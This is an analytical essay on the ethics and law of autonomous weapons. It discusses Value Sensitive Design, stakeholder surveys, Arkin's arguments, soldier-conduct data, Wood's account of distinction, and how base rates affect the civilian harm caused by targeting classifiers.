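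Friedman and her colleagues define a value loosely, as something that a person or group considers important in life. They reject the idea that a device is neutral until somebody uses it well or badly. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) illustrates the point with the safety catch on a gun. On an M16 rifle, it is a separate lever that the soldier must move before firing. On a Glock pistol, it is part of the trigger. Both prevent accidental shots and so protect the shooter and any bystanders. But the M16's lever also imposes a short delay that might save the person being aimed at, and the Glock's design removes that delay. A designer who lists safety as a value therefore still has to specify whom the weapon should keep safe.

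### The three investigations

VSD has a conceptual, an empirical and a technical part. In the conceptual part, the team works out which values are at stake, whose values count, and whether any value should override the rest. Friedman's group separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it and whom designers often ignore. A drone's crew are direct stakeholders, while a family living under its flight path counts as indirect even though the drone might kill them.

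The empirical investigation covers anything the team can observe, measure or document about the people involved. Researchers interview them, watch them work, or ask them to choose between competing values. In the technical investigation, the team studies how existing equipment supports or hinders the values it has identified, and designs new equipment to support them better.

The team repeats these investigations because the results of one can undermine the results of another. For example, the team may conclude from the conceptual work that an operator must be able to stop an attack, and the engineers may provide an abort command that works until three seconds before impact. If trials then show that operators need six seconds to understand the camera image, they will be too late to use the command in most of the cases it was meant for. The engineers must then move the deadline, or the team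 must rethink what it meant by stopping an attack.

Designers have reason to continue their work after delivery if a system uses machine learning, because it may change in use until it no longer embodies the values they gave it. Umbrello's doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), includes work on such systems with the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Umbrello and van de Poel want designers to monitor a system throughout its working life and redesign it if necessary. This is harder with a weapon than with a phone app, since its designers may never see how it behaves in combat.

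### From a value to a test

"Protect civilians" is too vague for an engineer to build, so designers usually translate it into a norm first. A norm states what people or the weapon must do in a given setting. Engineers then turn the norm into requirements they can test.

Suppose an army wants a drone that will search for armoured vehicles along a road near a village. The road is busy by day and almost empty at night. A team starting from the protection of civilians might arrive at the following, with invented figures:

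| Norm | Design requirement | Test criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only where few civilians are likely to be | The warhead cannot arm outside a strip 6 km long and 1 km wide that excludes the village | The drone never arms outside the strip, even when testers feed it false satellite positions |
| Attack only when few civilians are likely to be there | The warhead can arm only between 23:00 and 04:00, and disarms if the drone's two clocks disagree | The drone never arms outside those hours, even after a power failure |
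| Call off the attack if civilians appear | The drone accepts an abort command until 4 seconds before impact, then steers to an empty spot chosen in advance | The drone obeys 299 abort commands in a row |

The test requires 299 successes in a row because, if the abort function failed once in a hundred attempts, the chance of that happening would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, as long as the trials were independent and resembled the conditions of war. To show a rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 successes.

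The table also helps when somebody wants to change the design. An engineer who finds the time limit inconvenient can see which norm it serves and must suggest another way of serving it. But the tests show only whether the drone meets the requirements, and it takes experience to learn whether the requirements protect anyone. A drone can pass every test and still kill civilians, for example if a family flees along the road at midnight and the operator mistakes them for soldiers.

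*Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022) describes an oversight framework that also covers this later stage. Before deployment, people turn values into norms and norms into requirements. During deployment, they monitor the system's inputs and outputs against those requirements. Afterwards, a review body can call the people responsible to account, and its findings go into the requirements for the next deployment. Verdiesen and her colleagues treat the system as a black box, so oversight does not depend on understanding its inner workings. For the road drone, a record of where and when the warhead armed would be enough to check two of the three requirements, even if no one could explain how its software recognises a tank. A duty to avoid excessive civilian harm is harder to monitor this way, because sensors cannot record whether harm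 was excessive.

### When two values conflict

The abort function makes it hard to decide what the drone should do when it loses its radio link, because the operator's ability to intervene then conflicts with the safety of the soldiers the drone is supposed to defend. If the drone holds fire, it won't carry out an attack that the operator can't stop. But an enemy with a jammer could then protect every vehicle on the road, and those vehicles may go on to kill the soldiers.

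Boshuijzen-van Burken uses the term "moral overload" for the difficulty of satisfying several values at once. She takes it from Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues, who see such conflicts as a stimulus for innovation. The designers of the road drone could therefore start by looking for equipment that reduces the conflict, such as an antenna that is harder to jam. They might also launch the drone closer to the road, so that less can change there while it flies.

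Some conflict will probably remain. The team could then set a minimum level of protection for civilians and make the soldiers as safe as it can without going below that level. Without a link, the drone would hold fire anywhere on the public road, but could continue inside a smaller area that a patrol had found empty within the past hour. Some enemy vehicles would get through. A team that gave more weight to its own soldiers' safety might make this area larger, and the three investigations would not prove it wrong. By using the method, the team would at least leave a record of who accepted which risk on whose behalf.

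### Umbrello's case for designing weapons this way

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Umbrello (2019) notes that several states are already developing such weapons. He thinks a ban would only drive the research to places where nobody could govern or monitor it. He also expects benefits if the technical problems can be solved, including fewer war crimes and less psychological trauma among soldiers. Since every weapon carries values, he would rather have designers choose those values in a principled way. He favors VSD because engineers can add it to their existing practices. Galliott, who co-wrote the minimally-just proposal, supports this approach in his foreword to Umbrello's later book, *Designed for Death*, calling it a middle path between a total ban and no governance.

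Umbrello proposes starting with the law of war and the rules of engagement, because both already exist and programming a complete moral theory would be far more complicated. He says international bodies govern both, so building them into weapons would bring the weapons under international governance. International bodies do govern the law of war, but rules of engagement are largely a force's own orders. A weapon that follows them perfectly is under its own army's control, which may be desirable but is not international governance.

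Boshuijzen-van Burken agrees that the law is a minimum, but thinks this account makes the weapon look neutral until somebody programs the law into it. She finds values throughout the hardware and software, in choices such as the number and type of sensors, the balance between false alarms and missed detections, and the battery life. A bigger battery lets a drone search for longer, which gives the situation on the ground more time to change after the commander decides to launch. A team that considered ethics only when coding the law into the weapon would overlook that risk.

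In his dissertation, Umbrello argues that the debate about "full" autonomy has paid too little attention to how armies plan attacks and how engineers design weapons. He therefore looks for human control at two levels, military operations, where people plan the mission before launch and manage it while it is under way, and system design. He concludes that a weapon that selects and engages its own targets need not be a problem if people have enough control at both levels.

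Merel Ekelhof's research on F-16 pilots, which Boshuijzen-van Burken discusses, supports part of this. Ekelhof found that many people and several steps are involved before a pilot releases a bomb. The pilot relies on superiors to check that the target is lawful, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release, and on the bomb's guidance system to reach the target. So even an ordinary airstrike doesn't depend on one person who understands everything. But in the F-16 case, someone has selected and examined the specific target. The road drone's planners have approved only a stretch of road and a type of vehicle, and they cannot know in advance who will be standing beside the vehicle the drone finds.

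### Tracking and tracing

Umbrello's design level draws on two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts those reasons depend on.

The commander on the road wants to destroy armoured vehicles because they are about to attack a bridge. If the crew has abandoned one of them and children are climbing on it, she no longer has that reason to destroy it. A drone that recognises only the shape of the vehicle will attack anyway. To satisfy the tracking condition, its designers would list the facts that would change the commander's mind and deal with each one. They might add a sensor that can detect children, limit the drone's use to hours when children are unlikely to be outside,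 or keep an operator who can see the children.

An operator who sees only a blurred rectangle and the word "confirm" would approve the attack on the children too, so requiring an operator's approval is not enough by itself. In a narrow enough setting, a weapon might satisfy the condition without anyone approving each shot. For example, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles far out at sea has few other facts to respond to, as long as no airliner comes near.

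Tracing requires that, for whatever the weapon does, at least one human in the chain of design and use understands its capabilities and likely effects and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which has an operator type a name to accept a mission, would meet part of this requirement. But the typed name is not enough if the operator doesn't know how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank. The designer has to explain the weapon's limits in terms its users understand, and the army has to train them and give them enough time to judge. Meeting the tracing condition does not settle whether that person would answer for a wrongful death.

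The two conditions can conflict. A large neural network may detect more of the facts that matter to a commander, such as the children on the vehicle, but be harder for any person to understand. A fixed boundary on a map is easy to understand but can't detect any of those facts. The road drone could use both, which would confine the network's mistakes to a known area but protect only the people outside it.

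### Verdiesen's studies of values

All this assumes that designers know which values people hold. Verdiesen was a major and a student at Delft University of Technology when she began to study this question. In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2020) used VSD to examine how people perceive such weapons. Building a weapon was well beyond the scope of a student thesis, so for the technical investigation she proposed a research tool modelled on the Moral Machine, a website that collects people's judgements about dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

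Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported two experiments, one with personnel of the Dutch Ministry of Defence and one with civilians. Participants read about a vehicle speeding toward a supply convoy in a conflict area. The researchers compared responses to a human-controlled drone and an autonomous weapon on nine values or related factors: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous weapon and thought it showed less respect for the dignity of human life.

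Neither sample was representative, so the results do not show what the Dutch public thinks. Boshuijzen-van Burken also questions the scenario, which may itself influence the values that people report. Soldiers who have served abroad may remember real danger when they read about a fast car, whereas most Dutch civilians will picture something remote. Verdiesen and colleagues adopted a definition of autonomous weapons that covers only attacks nobody can stop after launch, which would exclude the road drone because it has an abort command.

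Verdiesen and Dignum then turned to experts. They invited 33, of whom 14 took part in two online panels, and 12 gave usable answers. The participants came from the military, foreign policy, industry, research and non-governmental organisations. In the scenario, soldiers are clearing a road of improvised bombs, and an armed drone protecting them detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres away. The experts ranked the drone's possible responses, discussed the values involved, and ranked them again:

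| Response to people aiming weapons at the soldiers | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the soldiers and do nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| Ask permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identify all three people by face as enemy members with 99% confidence, then ask permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Attack automatically on recognising the weapons | 4 | 5 |
| Identify all three people by face as enemy members with 99% confidence, then attack automatically | 5 | 4 |
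| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The three responses that leave the attack to people ranked above both automatic ones in each round. Only the two automatic responses swapped places between rounds. Verdiesen and Dignum attribute this change to the discussion, but most participants said they had not changed their ranking, or had not meant to. The swap might be chance, because the study had twelve participants and no comparison group that ranked the responses twice without a discussion.

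The panel's disagreement about the figure of 99% is more useful to a designer. An expert in computer vision considered it too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable. If the road drone's designers put that number on an operator's screen, one operator might hesitate and another might fire. From a prepared list, participants chose safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability as relevant. They also named things missing from the list, including distinction. If the researchers had used only their own list, the results would have left out distinction, which is a basic legal duty.

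### The Australian sessions

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken's group in Australia went further towards requirements in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023). The researchers conducted seven interviews, then held a two-hour online session with 17 people, including engineers, lawyers, ethicists and former military personnel. Participants worked on a shared digital board under the names of fruits or animals, so that rank and confidence would have less influence. They listed threats to Australia, suggested autonomous systems that could help, and named 51 values. Then they matched values to particular systems and tried to turn the values into norms, behaviour or design requirements.

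For a drone that drops bombs, their suggestions included a log of its decisions, a message to a human before each attack, a designated person to account for the results, video for outside review, and proof that the drone could hit its targets and spare everything else. They also wanted programming that would always comply with IHL. The log is close to something an engineer can build and test, but "always comply with IHL" is still a value phrased as an instruction, and almost all the work of translating it into requirements remains.

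The group noticed a conflict between having a human in the loop and responding quickly. After considering several technical solutions, participants concluded that distrust of autonomous systems caused most of the conflict. This seems right if people want human control only to prevent mistakes, since a trustworthy machine would remove the need for it. But if they think a person should decide whether to kill however good the machine is, greater reliability won't remove the conflict, because the person will still need time to decide.

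### What nearly 2,000 Australians chose

The session's results went into a larger study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*. It surveyed 1,980 Australians between March and May 2023 and weighted the results to match the population by age, gender and education. Participants had a fictional budget that covered roughly a quarter of the available options, so they had to give up some values to get others, whereas ordinary opinion polls let people say that every value is important.

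Before the design tasks, 54% said they supported autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. Another 25% opposed them unless they were better at it than humans, 8% opposed them even if they were better, and 13% did not know.

In the first task, participants improved a submarine that clears mines. They could pay for more human control, more sensors, more batteries, or more parts from Australia and its allies. On human control, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous and 61% chose the smallest increase, which required human permission when the submarine was less than 99% certain. About 7% wanted to require permission every time.

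The second task was about a drone that drops bombs and hits its intended target in 98% of cases. Participants chose from seven features:

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
| Attachment for spreading seeds | 18% |
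| Swarm mode | 10% |

A statistical analysis sorted the participants into three groups by their pattern of choices. Nobody in the largest group (58% of participants) chose human-assisted decision making, while almost everybody in the smallest (19%) did. Everyone in the remaining group chose the emergency communication system, and about two in five also chose human assistance.

The 72% of Australian respondents who left out human assistance were not necessarily content for a drone to bomb people without human involvement. Some may have wanted human assistance but wanted two other features more, and the shares would probably change if the prices were different. Some features also had little to do with bombing. Participants explained the emergency communication system by recalling bushfires that cut off their phones, and the seed attachment came from a session in which people had also discussed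 planting trees. The seven features did not include an option not to build the drone, so opponents could record their opposition only in the earlier question.

The two tasks differed in weapon, options and format, so Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues compare them mainly through participants' written explanations, which are easier to interpret. Participants often said that human control matters when a mistake could kill someone, which is more likely with bombs over inhabited land than with mines deep underwater. Of those who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human assistance for the drone. Many of those who chose video wanted to check what the drone had hit or to improve it, although the researchers had offered the feature mainly for accountability. A designer who knew only that 40% wanted video might store the recordings for engineers and never let an outside investigator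 see them.

### Whose values count?

Umbrello's 2019 proposal draws primarily on the values of military stakeholders. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that this undermines one of Umbrello's own aims, making the weapons more acceptable to society. Umbrello could reply that soldiers know how such weapons would be used, and that the law of war already reflects civilians' interests. The Australian group session, by contrast, included no serving members of the defence force, because the university's research ethics rules excluded them. Former military personnel took part, but they may never have used the kind of system the group was designing.

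The researchers in these studies consulted nobody as a likely target of the weapons. The Australian team chose stakeholders by a method that prioritizes people affected by a technology, and they named citizens of hostile nations among them. But the affected people at their group session were older Australians and representatives of the international community, and their survey was for Australian residents. Nobody took part in the Dutch experiments or expert panels as a likely target either.

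A government can't easily survey people in a country it expects to fight, and they might reasonably refuse to help design the weapon. Supporters can add that international humanitarian law protects these people whether or not anyone asks their opinion. The Martens clause, a provision from 1899, even protects them where no specific rule applies, by appealing to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. But the law doesn't supply the detail a requirement needs. People who have lived under drone patrols could tell the road drone's designers when families travel, where they shelter and what a farmer carries at night. Designers could ask refugees or survivors of earlier wars without contacting an enemy population, although they might not want to take part either.

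### Designing in secret

Secrecy makes every kind of consultation harder. Boshuijzen-van Burken notes that classified projects may limit outsiders to abstract discussion just when the technical details begin to matter. She suggests using hypothetical cases, or holding separate meetings so that secret information does not pass between groups. The first suggestion is workable, since the Australian studies used hypothetical systems and produced real disagreements, but it does not let participants check what becomes of their advice. They might ask for a cautious threshold and never learn that the finished drone has a different one. An independent reviewer with security clearance could check for them, if the army agreed to appoint one.

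Military purchasing also interrupts the repetition that VSD depends on. Boshuijzen-van Burken expects that the people who did the conceptual work may have moved to another job by the time the engineers have something to show them. In her literature review she found few reports of a complete VSD process for any technology and none for autonomous systems, though she allows that practitioners may use the method without publishing. There is therefore no public evidence yet that a weapon designed this way harms fewer civilians than one designed in the usual way. Critics also suspect that the consultations are mainly meant to make such weapons look respectable. The Australian government's funding of her group's work, through a defence research centre, will not remove that suspicion.

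### Ranking values without a theory

Even perfect consultation would leave the team with a list of values and no obvious way to rank them. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren, whose criticism Boshuijzen-van Burken reports, argue that VSD needs explicit ethical commitments. Without them, it cannot distinguish moral values from preferences and may serve a majority at the expense of a minority. In the Australian survey's budget exercise, for example, only 26% of participants paid for a geographical restriction, but that does not make keeping a bomber away from a hospital optional. Designers can learn from such an exercise what participants would give up, but participants can easily give up a duty owed to people outside the survey.

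Defenders have several answers. Friedman and her colleague David Hendry hold that justice is one of three objective values that belong in every VSD project, so stakeholders do not decide everything. Umbrello separates values that a design must respect from values that it should promote, and takes design norms from published principles for socially beneficial AI. He also recommends tests that expose bias in people's moral intuitions, such as a preference for whatever already exists. A more practical reply is that people with different moral theories often agree on what to do. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights can both support the road drone's abort command without agreeing on why.

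That reply covers many design decisions, but it fails where the theories give different answers. Suppose letting the drone attack without a radio link would probably save five soldiers and kill one villager. A utilitarian may accept this, while someone who believes in rights may not. The team could learn from more interviews how many people take each side, but it would still have to decide what the drone does when it loses the link.

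## Can a machine apply the law of war as well as a soldier?

A drone that attacks without a radio link has only its own software to tell a fighter from a villager. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. He doesn't expect machines to be perfect, but he thinks people behave badly enough in battle for a machine to improve on them.

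Arkin's most persuasive reason is that a machine need not protect itself. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores a warning. A frightened soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or has faulty brakes, and if he waits to find out he may die. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can wait. Arkin adds that a machine feels no anger and won't take revenge. He also hopes that machines will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. It may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Machines could also combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. A robot working beside soldiers could record and report crimes, which might deter some of them.

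Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, looting, ethnic cleansing, the punishment of a population, error and accident. He calls these forms of thinking alien to artificial intelligence. That is fair for revenge, but a government can calmly decide to punish a village and draw the kill zone around it, and the drone will carry out the policy without hatred or reluctance. Software can also cause errors and accidents. Arkin's argument is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit against orders.

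Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) go much further in *The Future of War*. They conclude that only "ethical" weapons should replace humans in war, and that soldiers should then leave the fighting to them. By "ethical" they mean only that a weapon follows the law of war and its rules of engagement, and that it judges targets at least as well as people do. They want states to ban autonomous weapons that fail either condition and encourage the development of those that meet both. They deliberately set aside whether anyone can build such a weapon, so their conclusion is about what should happen if someone does.

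Part of their support is an argument they take from Joseph Nadeau. An agent is responsible only if it acts freely, and it acts freely only if it has reasons before it acts. People mostly make up their reasons afterwards. A machine built on a theorem prover or a neural network always acts on reasons contained in its programming, so only machines can act ethically. This uses "reason" in two senses. Pixels that resemble a rifle cause a network to label someone a fighter, but a cause is not yet a consideration in favour of shooting him. If causes are enough, human acts have them too. If only considerations count, Nadeau needs to show that a neural network has any. (Whether lawful behaviour requires moral understanding at all is a separate dispute.)

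The practical part of Umbrello and colleagues' case is stronger. Tired and frightened soldiers shoot less accurately, and distress leads some of them to mistreat people, while a machine doesn't tire. But the argument holds only if the machine judges targets as well as a person does. They suggest that sensors could meet this condition by gathering as much data as people do or more, but a weapon can have better data and still draw worse conclusions. A machine that outperforms people at finding tanks in a desert may also be useless at searching a house with a family inside, so success in one task wouldn't justify removing soldiers from all of them.

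### The 2006 survey

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. A Mental Health Advisory Team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team was meant to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007) explains that commanders in Iraq also asked the team, for the first time, to examine ethical conduct so that the Army could improve its training.

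About 10% of the respondents reported mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents agreed that troops should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information. Despite their ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Arkin also reports that angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

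The results alarmed the Army. General David Petraeus wrote to his troops in Iraq that adherence to their values distinguished them from their enemy, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. She was right to distinguish thoughts from actions, but a tenth of the respondents had reported actions.

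The survey's implications for weapons are less clear. The published questions about respondents' own conduct cover insults, damage and blows. Armed drones do not search houses or hit people, and the questions do not cover the decision an autonomous weapon would take over, which is whether to fire at a particular person. Each respondent also judged for himself what had been "necessary". Some may have hidden what they did, even anonymously, and others may have sounded more brutal than they were. The survey is good evidence that many soldiers in Iraq had attitudes that should worry any commander, but it does not measure how often soldiers shot people unlawfully or compare soldiers with machines.

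Arkin's older evidence from Vietnam has a similar weakness, because it counts witnesses and perpetrators together. A 1975 study found that every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants.

### What an hour of training changed

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) later used the same questions to measure how far soldiers can improve. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* describes their study of an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers during a 15-month tour of Iraq. Leaders gave ethics training to the leaders below them, who trained their own subordinates, until everyone had taken part. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start a discussion. Before the training,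 397 of the brigade's soldiers answered the questions, and 421 did so about three months after it.

| Soldiers' answers | Iraq survey, 2006 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 36% | 59% |
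| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 42% | 64% |

(Published figures from the 2006 survey do not always agree. Arkin's version of the last row implies that 55% of soldiers would report the comrade.)

The study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers could not follow individual soldiers. People who have just heard their officers condemn misconduct may also be less willing to admit to it. The fall in hitting and kicking could be chance. But more soldiers in the second group had fired a weapon or seen dead bodies, which one would expect to make their behaviour worse, so the training probably helped.

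Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the law of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The brigade's answers suggest that an hour or so with a good officer can change behaviour considerably, but they also partly support him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, soldiers in the 2006 survey who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as others to hit or kick a non-combatant. Warner and colleagues found that post-traumatic stress no longer predicted mistreatment once they allowed for how much combat a soldier had seen, which was the strongest predictor. Armies can train soldiers, but they can't fight wars without exposing them to combat, whereas repeated combat does not make a machine angrier.

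### Rules that are easy to code and rules that aren't

Even if a machine doesn't panic, it must still identify whom it may lawfully attack. Software can easily check a target's position against a stored boundary or its distance from a listed hospital, and fatigue doesn't make it less accurate. Arkin's governor applied such rules in simulation, but its targets had already been identified.

Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that many military objects are also easy to recognise. Some missiles home in on radar signals. Ships' guns fire at objects with the speed and heading of an incoming missile, and nothing civilian moves like that. Most autonomous weapons in use or development attack equipment of this kind, not people, and the weapons' mistakes are often foreseeable. For example, some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of heavy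 vehicles, so they may attack a bulldozer or a tractor. A commander who knows of a building site nearby can choose another weapon.

Recognising surrender is harder, though perhaps less hard than critics assume. Some philosophers argue that a machine would have to work out what a person intends. Wood replies that the law protects someone who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so the attacker does not have to guess what that person is thinking. A soldier can drop his weapon and raise his hands, a ship can lower its flag, and an aircraft can waggle its wings. Software can look for these signals, but they are not always clear. A man with a broken arm may raise only one hand, and another may throw down his rifle so that he can run faster to a machine gun. The weapon also has to be close enough to see the signal and slow enough to react in time, which a missile half a second from impact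 cannot do.

The rule on wounded soldiers protects anyone who "should be recognised" as unable to fight. A soldier clearing a trench can recognise more than a pilot flying over it, and courts judge each by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. Wood argues that a weapon's limitations restrict where a commander may use it and do not excuse anyone. He rejects a reading of the rule that would hold a drone with a poor camera to a lower standard because it collects less information. On his account, a commander who sends a nearly blind drone into a trench full of wounded men is wrong to launch it.

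Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection for as long as they do so. For conflicts in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood proposes that an autonomous weapon treat everyone as a civilian until they are armed and use their arms in a way that permits an attack, for instance by pointing a gun at friendly troops. Checking both conditions is partly a matter of recognising objects and posture. The rule would miss a lookout, a man directing mortar fire by telephone and a woman burying a roadside bomb, all of whom may be taking a direct part. Wood accepts this, since the law requires people to treat doubtful cases as civilians, but it would leave soldiers exposed to attacks such as the mortar fire. The rule could also permit an attack on a civilian who is taking no part in hostilities. A shopkeeper guarding his door against looters may point a rifle down the street just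 as a patrol comes round the corner, and a soldier who sees the shop and the broken windows behind him might understand what he is doing.

### Twenty combatants among a thousand people

Even software that distinguishes combatants from civilians well can be dangerous in a crowd. In an invented example, a drone watches a market with 1,000 people in it, of whom 20 are combatants. The drone's classifier, the software that sorts people into combatants and civilians, flags 95% of the combatants and only 1% of the civilians.

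It correctly flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 1% of the 980 civilians, or about 10 people. About 29 people now have a flag, and a third of them are civilians. The classifier makes few mistakes per civilian, but there are 49 times as many civilians as combatants for it to make them on. In general, if p is the share of combatants in the crowd, d the share of them that the classifier flags, and f the share of civilians that it flags, then

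civilians among those flagged = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp].

If engineers could cut the false-alarm rate f to 0.1% and still detect 95% of combatants, the drone would flag only one civilian on average, and civilians would make up about 5% of those flagged. That would take a better classifier. A commander who has to use the existing one can only raise the firing threshold, meaning how certain the software must be before it flags someone. This makes it miss more combatants:

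| Firing threshold | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (95% of combatants, 1% of civilians) | 19 of 20 | 9.8 of 980 | 34% |
| Medium (80% of combatants, 0.1% of civilians) | 16 of 20 | 1.0 of 980 | 6% |
| High (50% of combatants, 0.01% of civilians) | 10 of 20 | 0.1 of 980 | 1% |

Moving from the low to the medium threshold spares about nine civilians and lets three more combatants escape. Moving from medium to high spares about one more civilian and lets six more combatants escape. Whether this second change is worth making depends on what those six will do next. If they are about to attack the market, the high threshold may lead to more civilian deaths than it prevents. If they are off duty and shopping there, the army can wait for them to leave.

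The same classifier would do well in a camp of 1,000 people, half of them combatants. At the low threshold, it would flag 475 combatants and 5 civilians, so only 1% of those flagged would be civilians. A manufacturer can therefore quote excellent test results for a weapon that would be unlawful to use in most towns.

The certainty figure on the screen can mislead people for the same reason. If engineers set up the software with test images in which half the people were combatants, it would report 99% certainty that each person it flags is a combatant. In the market the correct figure is 66%. Arkin's governor, with a threshold of 95%, would accept all 29 flagged people as combatants, about 10 of them wrongly. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't specify how much doubt, but a one-in-three chance that the person is a civilian is surely enough.

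The drone can look again before anyone fires. If the second look were independent of the first, requiring two flags would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01%, and the drone would still find about 90% of combatants. But a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle from above will usually still be carrying it a minute later, so the second look will often repeat the same error. Different evidence, such as the sound of a shot or a closer view from the side, would help more.

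### Sharkey's objection and Wood's reply

The roboticist Noel Sharkey co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to seek a treaty against autonomous weapons. In 2010 he wrote that no robot or artificial intelligence had the properties needed to tell combatants from civilians. Wood, who quotes him, thinks critics like Sharkey misunderstand what the law requires of a weapon. The duty to distinguish falls on the people who attack. A rifle can't tell combatants from civilians, but it is a lawful weapon because a soldier can aim it. Wood adds that some autonomous systems already distinguish lawful targets reliably in limited settings.

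The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wood's best examples are missiles, radars and warships, while Sharkey's sentence is about people. A gun can reliably shoot down missiles far out at sea without being able to tell a soldier from a fisherman, because people have put it where there are no fishermen. Wood's evidence that machines can recognise people is much thinner than his evidence for equipment. He claims that they can already recognise uniforms about as well as soldiers can, but the works he cites for this are a think-tank report from 2016 and a law article from 2020. For recognising surrender, he relies on accounts of South Korean sentry guns whose abilities he describes as "claimed". Sharkey's sentence dates from 2010, however, and computer vision has improved a great deal since then.

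In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood complained that critics treat reliability as one simple measure. The market example supports him, because the same classifier can be acceptable in a camp but disastrous in a crowd. The objection also applies to supporters who call a weapon "reliable" without saying where it would be used.

Wood's most provocative case is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians, mostly cleaners and secretaries, usually work inside, and there is an office building next door. The attacker's lawyers would accept up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and might harm people in the offices. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises combat dress very well and weapons moderately well. Wood expects it to kill every soldier inside, but also three to five civilians,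 because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

Many people would say that the drone breaks the rule of distinction because it picks out the cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood replies that the commander has directed both weapons at the same lawful target, the command centre, and in both cases foresees civilian deaths but does not want them. Because the drone causes fewer of these deaths and attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, he concludes that the law could even *require* the commander to use it, unless the army badly needs it for another mission. He acknowledges that part of this argument is controversial among lawyers, and that some would already object to the bomb.

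The comparison with the bomb is a good one, but Arkin's governor would not make it, because the governor stops searching at the first acceptable weapon. Wood's commander should compare every feasible option, including attacking at night, when the cleaners have gone home, or having a person fly the same drone by remote control. An operator who can see that the supposed rifle is a mop will hold fire.

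Wood's drone also falls short of his own standard. He says in the same article that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless they make a single strike that cannot hit anyone already wounded. Unlike a bomb, a drone that moves from room to room gives people time to surrender. But as he describes it, this drone recognises uniforms and weapons but not raised hands, so it would kill a uniformed clerk who stood up and surrendered. Engineers might be able to add the missing function, which would make his example much stronger.

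### Why twenty?

The limit of 20 civilian deaths could not come from a sensor. Wood calls the number purely illustrative and says that precise values for harms and gains are notoriously contentious, although military lawyers must still evaluate them roughly. To automate a proportionality judgement, a programmer would have to put dead civilians and damaged homes on the same scale as a captured bridge or a six-hour delay to an enemy attack, and the law does not specify how to convert between them.

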